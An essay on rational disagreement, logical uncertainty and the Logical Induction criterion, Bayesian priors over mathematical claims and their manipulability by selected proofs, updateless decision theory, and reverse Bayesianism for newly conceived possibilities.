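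People favour their own impressions, though they criticise others for it. Cowen and Hanson cite a survey in which 94% of professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague. In another, almost half of the sociologists expected to become one of the top ten leaders in their field. Cowen and Hanson conclude that most disagreements are dishonest, by which they mean that people break standards of rationality they hold others to, usually without noticing.

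Cowen and Hanson also estimate how rare it is to meet those standards. If one person in 10,000 met them, and two billion people had each had a hundred long conversations with random others, about 1,000 pairs should have recognised each other and stopped having self-favouring disagreements. Cowen and Hanson know of no such pairs, except perhaps among cults and fans. The estimate is crude, and two people who had quietly stopped disagreeing would be easy to overlook.

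Cowen and Hanson suggest looking for signs of self-deception, such as self-interest, strong emotion or an inability to state supporting arguments, and disagreeing only with people who show more of them than you do. But self-deceivers can pick whichever signs favour them. Always taking a middle position doesn't solve the problem either, because people can disagree about where the middle is. Cowen and Hanson admit that they have no general recipe, so a person who accepts their argument is in much the same position as Dai's robot.

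Yudkowsky rejects what he calls modest epistemology, the general policy of distrusting your own judgment where others disagree. He thinks its defenders rely on a rule that you should judge your reliability only by some very broad class you belong to, such as people who think their way of reasoning is good, and ignore anything that seems to set you apart, since everyone in the class thinks they are different. He argues that this rule leads to absurd conclusions. For example, dreamers usually think they are awake, so you would have to assign a probability of about a third to being asleep now. A good Bayesian conditions on all the evidence, including evidence about their own training and record.

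This is a good objection to the rule, but Cowen and Hanson don't need the rule. They let John and Mary use everything they know about each other's eyesight. Yudkowsky also accepts deference that rests on evidence. He once spent about two months writing a lesson on sunk costs against the advice of a colleague, Anna Salamon, who wanted to improvise one and see what happened. The lesson failed, and he became much more hesitant to disagree with her once she had heard his reasons.

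The remaining dispute is largely about how often you have trustworthy evidence that you reason better than the person you disagree with. Yudkowsky thinks many people have such evidence, while Cowen and Hanson suspect that most of it comes from self-deception. One reader pointed Yudkowsky to research on forecasting tournaments, where a careful combination of many forecasts beats almost every individual. Another replied that some people still outperform the average participant year after year. Both findings can be true, but they apply only to questions whose answers eventually become known.

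*In defence of epistemic modesty* suggests keeping two probabilities for a claim. For example, you might put a claim at 80% on your own assessment, while your actual probability is 60% once you account for your peers' opinions. The first number is usually more useful to tell others, because if everyone reported only the second, people who combined the reports would count the same opinions several times.

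Self-doubt can also go too far. *Epistemic modesty* (2017) describes a reasoner that becomes slightly less confident because its way of reasoning might be flawed. The corrected way of reasoning might be flawed too, so it corrects again, and so on until it believes hardly anything. Whether this happens depends on the size of the corrections. A reasoner that starts with 0.9 confidence and repeatedly moves a tenth of the remaining distance towards 0.5 will approach 0.5. If it moves a tenth of the remaining distance, then a hundredth, then a thousandth, and so on, it will settle at about 0.86.

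## Which belief state is the prior of a reasoner that is still computing

To judge or repair a prior, an agent has to work out what that prior implies. Dai's coin robot can do this because its prior covers a single toss. An agent with opinions about mathematics or long computer programs never finishes working out the implications, and its probabilities change as it thinks, even when it observes nothing. It therefore has a series of belief states and needs a reason to call one of them its prior.

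### Coherence and logical truth

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a computer whose output you can't predict. The output might depend on a coin toss you didn't see. Or you might know that all the program does is report whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, but not have worked out the digit. You can resolve the first uncertainty only by finding out about the coin, but you can resolve the second, which is called logical uncertainty, just by thinking.

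The laws of probability rule out uncertainty about the digit. If A implies B, a coherent agent must give B at least as high a probability as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit is a 7. That follows from the rules of arithmetic alone, so every claim implies it, including "1 + 1 = 2". A coherent agent must therefore be as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit isn't a 7, the agent must be certain that it isn't. Either way, the agent can't give "the digit is a 7" the probability of 1/10 that most people would.

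No real agent can meet this standard. One hundred basic claims have 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible combinations of truth values, and the obvious way to find out whether a formula built from them is always true is to check every combination. Arithmetic is worse, because no program that always finishes can sort its claims into two piles, with everything provable in one and everything refutable in the other. A program that computed coherent probabilities could do this by putting the claims with probability above 1/2 in the first pile, so no such program exists.

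The usual argument for coherence has the same impossible requirement. The philosopher Ellery Eells noted that a bookmaker can make a Dutch book against you just by knowing a logical fact that you don't. If you give "8,633 is prime" a probability of 0.6, someone who has factored the number can charge you 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it is prime, and be certain to keep your money.

Leonard Savage, whose decision theory economists use, worried about this in 1967. Suppose someone will pay you $10 for naming a remote digit of π. A guess is worth $1 on average, and working out the digit would cost $20 in computing time, so you should guess. But Savage's theory requires you to know the digit already, so it can't explain why guessing is sensible. He wanted a theory that accounted for the cost of thinking.

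In the same year, the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed requiring an agent to respect only the logical relations it has worked out. If A implies B but you haven't discovered this, you may give A a probability of 0.7 and B a probability of 0.4. Once you see the proof, you have to change at least one of them.

This removes the impossible demand but leaves very little of the original requirement. Hacking's rule doesn't determine whether you should lower A or raise B when you see the proof. Before you see a proof, it also lets you be 99% sure, for no reason, that some remote digit of π is a 9. Garrabrant and colleagues want a standard that covers probabilities before proofs are found.

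### A market in mathematical claims

Their standard applies to a whole sequence of belief states. Each day, the reasoner assigns probabilities to a finite list of sentences in a formal language. Meanwhile, a slow deductive process adds to a list of proven theorems. By day *n*, for example, it might have found every theorem of Peano arithmetic (a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers) with a proof of at most *n* characters.

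The reasoner's probabilities also serve as prices. If it gives a sentence a probability of 0.75, anyone can buy or sell a share in that sentence for 75 cents. The share is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false.

A trader is a rule that determines what to buy and sell each day from the prices so far. For example, one trader compares the price of a sentence with the price of its double negation, which must have the same truth value. If the sentence costs 50 cents and the double negation costs 58, the trader buys 0.08 shares of the sentence and sells 0.08 of the double negation. It gains 0.64 cents whether the sentence is true or false.

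The size of each trade must vary continuously with the prices, so a tiny change in price can't make a trader jump from buying to selling. This restriction handles sentences about the market itself, such as "this sentence is true if and only if its price today is below 50 cents". The sentence is true and worth buying at any price below 50 cents, but false and worth selling at 50 cents or above. If traders could switch abruptly at 50 cents, no price would balance their orders. If a trader's orders instead change continuously from buying to selling, it trades nothing at some price in between, and that can be the market price.

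A trader exploits the market if it can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. To define this, let *Tᵢ* be what the trader buys and sells on day *i*, including the cash it pays or receives. Let *W* be any assignment of true and false to the sentences that fits the basic rules of logic and everything proven by day *n*. The trader exploits the market if the values

$$W(T_1 + T_2 + \cdots + T_n)$$

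for all days *n* and all such assignments *W*, have a lower limit but no upper limit.

Suppose the reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, a trader buys one share a day, and the deductive process proves the sentence on day 10. Through day 9, the trader could still lose the $4.50 it has spent, because the sentence hasn't been proven. From day 10 onwards, every share is worth $1, so by day 1,000 the trader is $500 ahead, and its profit keeps growing.

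A sequence of belief states is a logical inductor if it meets the logical induction criterion, which requires that no efficiently computable trader exploits the market. A trader is efficiently computable if the time needed to work out its trades for day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. The criterion weakens the ban on Dutch books by considering only bookmakers with limited computing power. The reasoner may therefore be wrong about 8,633 for a while, but no efficiently computable trader can keep profiting from similar mistakes forever.

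Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an algorithm can meet this criterion for any deductive process. For any one trader, there are prices at which it makes no trades. Each day, their algorithm combines a growing number of traders into a single "supertrader" and chooses prices for it in the same way. The algorithm is far too slow for practical use, and it doesn't choose which questions to work on, so it leaves much of Savage's problem unsolved.

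### What an inexploitable reasoner learns

The probability of each sentence converges. If it kept falling below 0.4 and rising above 0.6 forever, a trader could buy at 40 cents, sell at 60, and make 20 cents each time. The limiting probabilities are also coherent, so every theorem ends up at 1, every refutable sentence ends up at 0, and the probabilities of sentences that the axioms leave undecided obey the laws of probability.

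A reasoner could easily achieve this alone by giving every sentence a probability of zero and raising it to 1 whenever a proof turned up. Logical inductors do better because they learn patterns before the proofs arrive. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but nobody can prove this in general, and running it takes longer and longer for larger inputs. For large enough *n*, an inductor will give a high probability to "the output for input *n* is 0, 1 or 2" by day *n*, even if the program would not finish running on that input until long afterwards. Otherwise, a trader could profit by buying these claims at a low price and waiting. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproven results after verifying enough of the earlier ones.

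When an inductor finds no useful pattern, it adopts the observed frequency as its probability. If digits far along in π are hard to predict, for example, it learns to give "this digit is a 7" a probability of about 1/10.

A logical inductor also learns to trust its later beliefs. Roughly, conditional on a later state assigning a claim more than 0.8, the present state assigns it at least about 0.8. This happens because traders can exploit predictable price changes. If today's price is 50 cents and market prices correctly predict an average price of 60 cents next month, a trader can profit by buying now and selling then. The reasoner can assign probabilities to claims about its own future prices, so traders can bet on those claims too.

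This closely resembles the reflection principle, but the reasoner doesn't have to change its beliefs by conditioning. Logical induction therefore gives a radical probabilist like Jeffrey a way to judge a whole history of changes, which Briggs's qualified principle couldn't. It is less useful for judging a single change. If a drug distorted the reasoner's prices for a week, traders could make only a limited profit from that week, so the criterion wouldn't rule out the distortion.

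All these results concern the long run, and Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that the known bounds on how long they take to hold are poor. So an agent that has to act today can't infer from these results that its current probabilities are any good.

### Why none of these states is the prior

If one state were the prior in the Bayesian sense, we could get all the later ones by conditioning it on the proofs found since. In a logical inductor, we generally can't, because an early state need not be coherent. Garrabrant and colleagues give an example in which the reasoner hasn't yet learned how "and" works with two sentences. On day 17, it gives one of them a probability of 0.01 and their conjunction 0.12. Conditioning on the first sentence would then give the other a probability of 0.12/0.01, or 1,200%.

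Each of the algorithm's states also lists only finitely many sentences and assigns probability zero to all the others. If neither a sentence nor its negation is on the list, both have probability zero. The algorithm later raises these probabilities, but even superconditioning cannot raise a probability from zero.

These zeros may only mark sentences the reasoner hasn't considered yet, and other logical inductors could avoid them. But the criterion gives the early states of any logical inductor no special role. Changing the prices on the first million days changes what any trader can earn on those days by only a limited amount, so a logical inductor remains one after the change. You could replace its first state with random numbers, and it would still have every property that *Logical Induction* proves.

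If you condition each day's state of a logical inductor on a new axiom, the resulting states form a logical inductor for the enlarged set of axioms. For example, you could start with a logical inductor that assumes no mathematical axioms and condition its states on Peano arithmetic. But this conditions every state in a sequence that was already changing for other reasons, rather than deriving the sequence from its first state.

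The limiting belief state looks most like a traditional prior. It is coherent, and it spreads probability over all the consistent ways of settling every sentence. If you add symbols for observations that the axioms don't constrain, it also predicts at least as well as Solomonoff's simplicity prior, apart from a constant factor, and sometimes much better. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, summarise this by saying that logical inductors learn from both experience and proofs, given enough time to think. But the reasoner doesn't start with this belief state, and approaches it without ever reaching it.

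### Keeping a prior over logic

A Bayesian could answer that this shows only how one algorithm works. Perhaps a better design would start with a proper prior over mathematical claims and condition it on each proof.

Solomonoff's prior looks like a natural choice, but its conditional probabilities can behave badly when it is applied to mathematics. To apply it, you could list all mathematical sentences, treat their truth values as a string of bits, and condition on more of the axioms of Peano arithmetic each day. The prior gives the infinite list of axioms a total probability of zero, so you would be conditioning on a set of axioms whose probability shrinks towards zero. Laplace's prior has a similar problem with the hypothesis that a coin will always land heads.

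One could instead choose a prior designed for logic. In the 1960s, the logician Haim Gaifman showed how to define coherent probabilities for mathematical sentences, and proposed that a reasoner who sees more and more cases of a general claim should approach certainty that it holds in every case. In 2013, Marcus Hutter and colleagues constructed a prior that meets this and several other requirements, but no program can approximate it. Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved that the same is true of any prior that has Gaifman's property, meets a weak form of coherence, and avoids extreme probabilities for claims that nobody can prove or refute. Logical inductors can be computed because they give up Gaifman's property.

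A Bayesian agent could instead start with a prior that obeys only the rules for "and", "or" and "not", and learn the rest of mathematics from proofs. A computer can use such a prior, but Demski found that people can manipulate the agent's beliefs while showing it only true statements.

### Manipulating a Bayesian with proofs

Suppose the agent gives an unsettled claim A a probability of 1/2. A manipulator knows a theorem B that the agent hasn't seen. The agent also gives B a probability of 1/2 and thinks A and B are unrelated. Since B is a theorem, "A implies B" is one too, and the manipulator shows the agent a proof of it.

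| | Before | After a proof of "A implies B" | After a proof of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| A without B | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| B without A | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Neither | 1/4 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Probability of A | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The first proof rules out "A without B", so the probability of A drops to 1/3, although B has nothing to do with A. Proving B itself to the agent would undo the effect, so the manipulator moves on to another theorem instead. Each new implication halves the odds of A, so ten of them reduce its probability to about 0.001.

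The manipulator can then reverse direction by proving "not-A implies C" for other theorems C. Each proof doubles the odds of A, so twenty proofs raise its probability from about 0.001 to about 0.999. No computable prior can be certain of all theorems in advance, so the manipulator can keep doing this forever, even though the agent conditions correctly each time and never hears anything false.

The agent mistakenly conditions on "A implies B" as if nobody had chosen to show it that statement. Conditioning on "someone can prove that A implies B" instead doesn't help. Demski showed that a manipulator can also drive the beliefs of an agent that does this up and down.

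In 2018 Demski published a solution that Sam Eisenstat had found. The prior covers both what is true and the order in which the agent will see proofs. It works like an urn containing every sentence, each with a positive weight, where the weights sum to 1. Someone draws sentences one at a time and rejects any that contradict the earlier ones by the rules for "and", "or" and "not". When the agent sees a proof of a sentence, it conditions on that sentence being drawn next. Its probability for a sentence A is the probability that A will eventually follow from the draws.

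For example, suppose that A, B and their negations have equal weights, and ignore more complicated sentences. After "A implies B" comes out, each of the four is equally likely to come next. If it is A, A is true. If it is not-A or not-B, A is false. If it is B, A still has an even chance. The probability of A is therefore 1/4 + 1/4 × 1/2 = 3/8, so the manipulator has still moved it, though less than before.

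More importantly, the agent's beliefs converge whatever order the manipulator chooses. The weights sum to 1, so all but a few theorems must have very small weights, and implications that involve those theorems barely affect A's probability. As long as A doesn't contradict anything drawn so far, the next sentence drawn will be A with at least the probability of A's weight. The same reasoning applies to not-A, so until a proof settles the question, A's probability stays between A's weight and 1 minus the weight of not-A.

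This result matters to anyone who wants to keep Bayesian priors, because it shows that an agent that is still computing can have a prior, condition on each proof, and resist this kind of manipulation. But it has a false model of where its proofs come from, since neither teachers nor mathematicians pick theorems at random. The agent also learns little from patterns. Seeing a program output 0, 1 or 2 on each of the first thousand inputs barely changes its opinion about the next output, because the draws are connected only by the requirement that they not contradict each other.

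A logical inductor learns that pattern, and its beliefs converge for any computable deductive process, including one that presents theorems in an order designed to mislead. The inductor has no prior. On present evidence it is the better reasoner in the long run, but nobody has shown that a Bayesian design couldn't match it.

### Choosing a state to act from

Which belief state counts as the prior matters a great deal in updateless decision theory, because the agent follows the plan that looks best from an earlier belief state. It may matter little for an agent that always acts on its latest beliefs.

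Suppose a reliable predictor offers you a deal that depends on a remote digit of π. If the digit is odd, the predictor asks you for $100. If it is even, the predictor pays you $300, but only if it predicts that you would have handed over the $100 had the digit been odd. Before you work out the digit, a policy of paying is worth

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 300 - \tfrac{1}{2} \times 100 = 100$$

dollars on average. After you find out that the digit is odd, paying just costs you $100. An agent that decides from this later state will refuse, so it could never have received the $300.

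The agent therefore does better in this case if it decides from a state in which it doesn't know the digit. But that state shouldn't be too early. An updateless agent can choose a policy that uses later calculations, such as "factor the number first and then decide whether to bet", but only if it has reasonable beliefs in that state about how those calculations will turn out. An early state of a logical inductor may lack such beliefs. For example, it may give two sentences together a higher probability than one of them alone, and then the agent can't sensibly compare policies that depend on both.

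One could say that an agent with an ordinary Bayesian prior should plan from the beginning. A logical inductor's first state could be random numbers, so planning from it would be absurd. The agent needs a state in which it knows enough mathematics to plan well but not enough to spoil its commitments, and the right state would differ from deal to deal. Updateless decision theory doesn't specify how to choose one.

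In *Reflective Bayesianism*, Demski finds three mistakes in the argument that an updateless agent, once it has chosen a state, would at least endorse its own way of making decisions. The argument is that the agent already follows whichever policy is best according to its prior, so it can't expect to do better by turning itself into a different kind of agent. Demski thinks most people who worked on the theory probably believed something like this at some point.

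The argument is mistaken because what the agent will do can differ from what it expects to do. Suppose the agent's future reasoning would lead to a choice worth 10, but the agent hasn't done that reasoning yet and thinks the choice is equally likely to be worth 10 or 0. It will then prefer to commit now to an option certainly worth 7, although this makes the outcome worse.

It also equates two kinds of expected value, the average you would get by running the prior's model of the world many times and the value the agent currently assigns. For example, 8,633 is not prime, so a bet that pays $1 if it is prime pays nothing in every run of an accurate model. But an agent that gives 8,633 a 0.6 probability of being prime values the bet at 60 cents.

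Finally, the argument assumes that no other policy could draw on more information about the world. But an agent can get better information just by thinking longer, so it may want to turn itself into an agent that thinks longer, even if that agent would end up with a completely different policy.

Demski's last point shows why an agent, judging by its early beliefs, may not want those beliefs to keep governing its choices. In a related criticism, Martín Soto argued in 2024 that updatelessness leaves most of these problems unsolved. An agent that commits early gives up the chance to use some of what it would learn, and it has to use its beliefs at the time to decide whether this is worthwhile. His criticism seems right, because updateless decision theory explains why an agent might gain by ignoring some of what it knows, but the agent still has to decide what to ignore.

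### Possibilities the agent hadn't conceived of

An agent's belief state can also change because it thinks of a possibility it had never considered. This is different from giving the possibility a probability of zero. Schipper (2025) points out in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism* that an agent that gives an event zero probability should happily bet everything it has against that event. An agent that has never thought of the event has no view about its negation either. The sentences missing from a logical inductor's list are more like events the agent has never thought of, since when a sentence and its negation are both missing, the algorithm gives both a probability of zero.

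The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for such changes called reverse Bayesianism. It says that when an agent becomes aware of new possibilities, it should keep the ratios between the probabilities of the old ones. Suppose you are drawing balls from an urn and expect red with probability 1/2, blue with probability 1/4, and some colour you haven't seen yet with probability 1/4. If you then draw a green ball, your probability for red should still be twice your probability for blue.

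The rule doesn't determine the rest of your new belief state. You could keep red at 1/2 and blue at 1/4 and divide the remaining 1/4 between green and any other colours however you like. You could also move to 0.4 for red, 0.2 for blue and 0.4 for everything else, which keeps red twice as likely as blue.

This freedom matters a lot for Demski's agent that considers only two biases for a coin, neither of them fair. Suppose that after exactly 450 heads in 900 tosses, it thinks of a fair coin, gives this new hypothesis a probability of 0.01, and keeps the other two equally probable. Reverse Bayesianism lets it treat the 0.01 as the hypothesis's probability either before or after the tosses. In the first case, it will now be practically certain that the coin is fair, while in the second, it will stay at 0.01 until it sees more tosses.

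Scientists usually do something like the former. Astronomers knew about the odd motion of Mercury's orbit long before Einstein explained it, but still counted it as strong evidence for general relativity. An ordinary Bayesian can't easily make sense of this, because it has considered every hypothesis from the start and has already taken the evidence into account. Garrabrant and colleagues think a reasoner with limited computing power should give new theories credit for explaining old evidence, but they say it is unclear whether logical inductors do so.

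Schipper also questions whether the agent should keep the old ratios, since it formed them using a list of possibilities that turned out to be incomplete. He thinks keeping them is reasonable after an ordinary discovery, but less so after one that transforms how the agent sees the world. Philosophers disagree about the rule too, and he lists de Canson among its defenders and Anna Mahtani among its critics.

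He suggests letting the agent assign probabilities to several priors and act on the most probable one. Suppose it gives 90% to a prior on which some claim has a probability of 1/2, and 10% to a prior on which the claim has a probability of 2/3. The agent then becomes aware of a second claim. The first prior might now have ten extensions, each with a probability of 9%, while the second has only one, with a probability of 10%. The agent therefore switches to the extension of the second prior, which it had considered much less likely. Every step preserves the old ratios, but to an outsider the agent seems to have broken the rule, because its probability for the first claim has jumped from 1/2 to 2/3.

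This result depends on the agent acting on only the most probable prior. If it averaged all the priors, its probability for the first claim would be about 0.517 before and after. So Schipper's example shows how a new idea could lead an agent to abandon its prior, but not that a small doubt must upset the old ratios.

Schipper adapted this approach from the economist Pietro Ortoleva, whose agents drop their favoured prior when they see something whose probability under that prior was below some threshold. This would help the agent watching the coin, because its prior made such an even split extremely improbable. But the agent would need another prior in reserve that allows for a fair coin. Neither proposal explains how an agent gets a good idea.

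Another problem is that an updateless agent may make a commitment before it has thought of something important. In response, Nicolas Macé, Jesse Clifton and a co-author proposed "open-minded updatelessness" in 2023. When the agent becomes aware of a new possibility, it revises its prior to include it, then reconsiders its commitments using the revised prior. It still ignores ordinary evidence that would tempt it to break them.

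Suppose you committed yourself to paying the predictor, and you now realise that it might be a fraud who always asks for $100 and never pays anyone. Let *q* be the probability you give to this. The policy of paying is then worth

$$(1-q) \times 100 - q \times 100$$

dollars, so you should keep your commitment only if *q* is below 1/2. Reverse Bayesianism requires you to go on treating odd and even digits as equally likely if the predictor is honest, but it doesn't determine *q*. An open-minded agent can correct a commitment it made in ignorance, but it needs some other way to decide what it would have believed if it had thought of the fraud earlier.

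### Judging earlier states from later ones

An agent can use its later belief states to judge whether its earlier ones were good, even if it never had a first prior to test for pre-rationality.

Suppose that on day 100 a reasoner gave each of 1,000 mathematical claims a probability of 0.9, and by day 10,000 it has proven 500 of them and refuted the rest. It can now see that its earlier state was much too confident about claims of this type. It can also ask why, and might find that it was relying on a rule of thumb that its programmer liked but that had no connection with which claims were true. It would then have judged the origin of its beliefs without using a pre-prior.

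The coin robot couldn't do anything similar because it had only one opinion and no further thinking to do. A logical inductor expects its later belief states to be better than its present one, so it has a reason to accept its later judgment before knowing what it will be.

To treat its later belief state as better, the agent needs to think that the changes in between will come from more proofs, observations and corrected mistakes, since Briggs's drug case shows that coming later isn't enough. The agent can partly check where the changes come from by comparing how well its earlier and later states predicted results it hadn't yet seen in either state.

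This way of judging the past works less well for questions that nobody ever settles. Two logical inductors that begin differently will eventually agree on every claim that their shared axioms prove or refute, but they can disagree forever about claims that the axioms leave open, including claims about parts of the world that they never observe. If the drunk programmer's optimism affected only those open claims, it might persist in the AI's later states, and the AI would have no results to correct it with.
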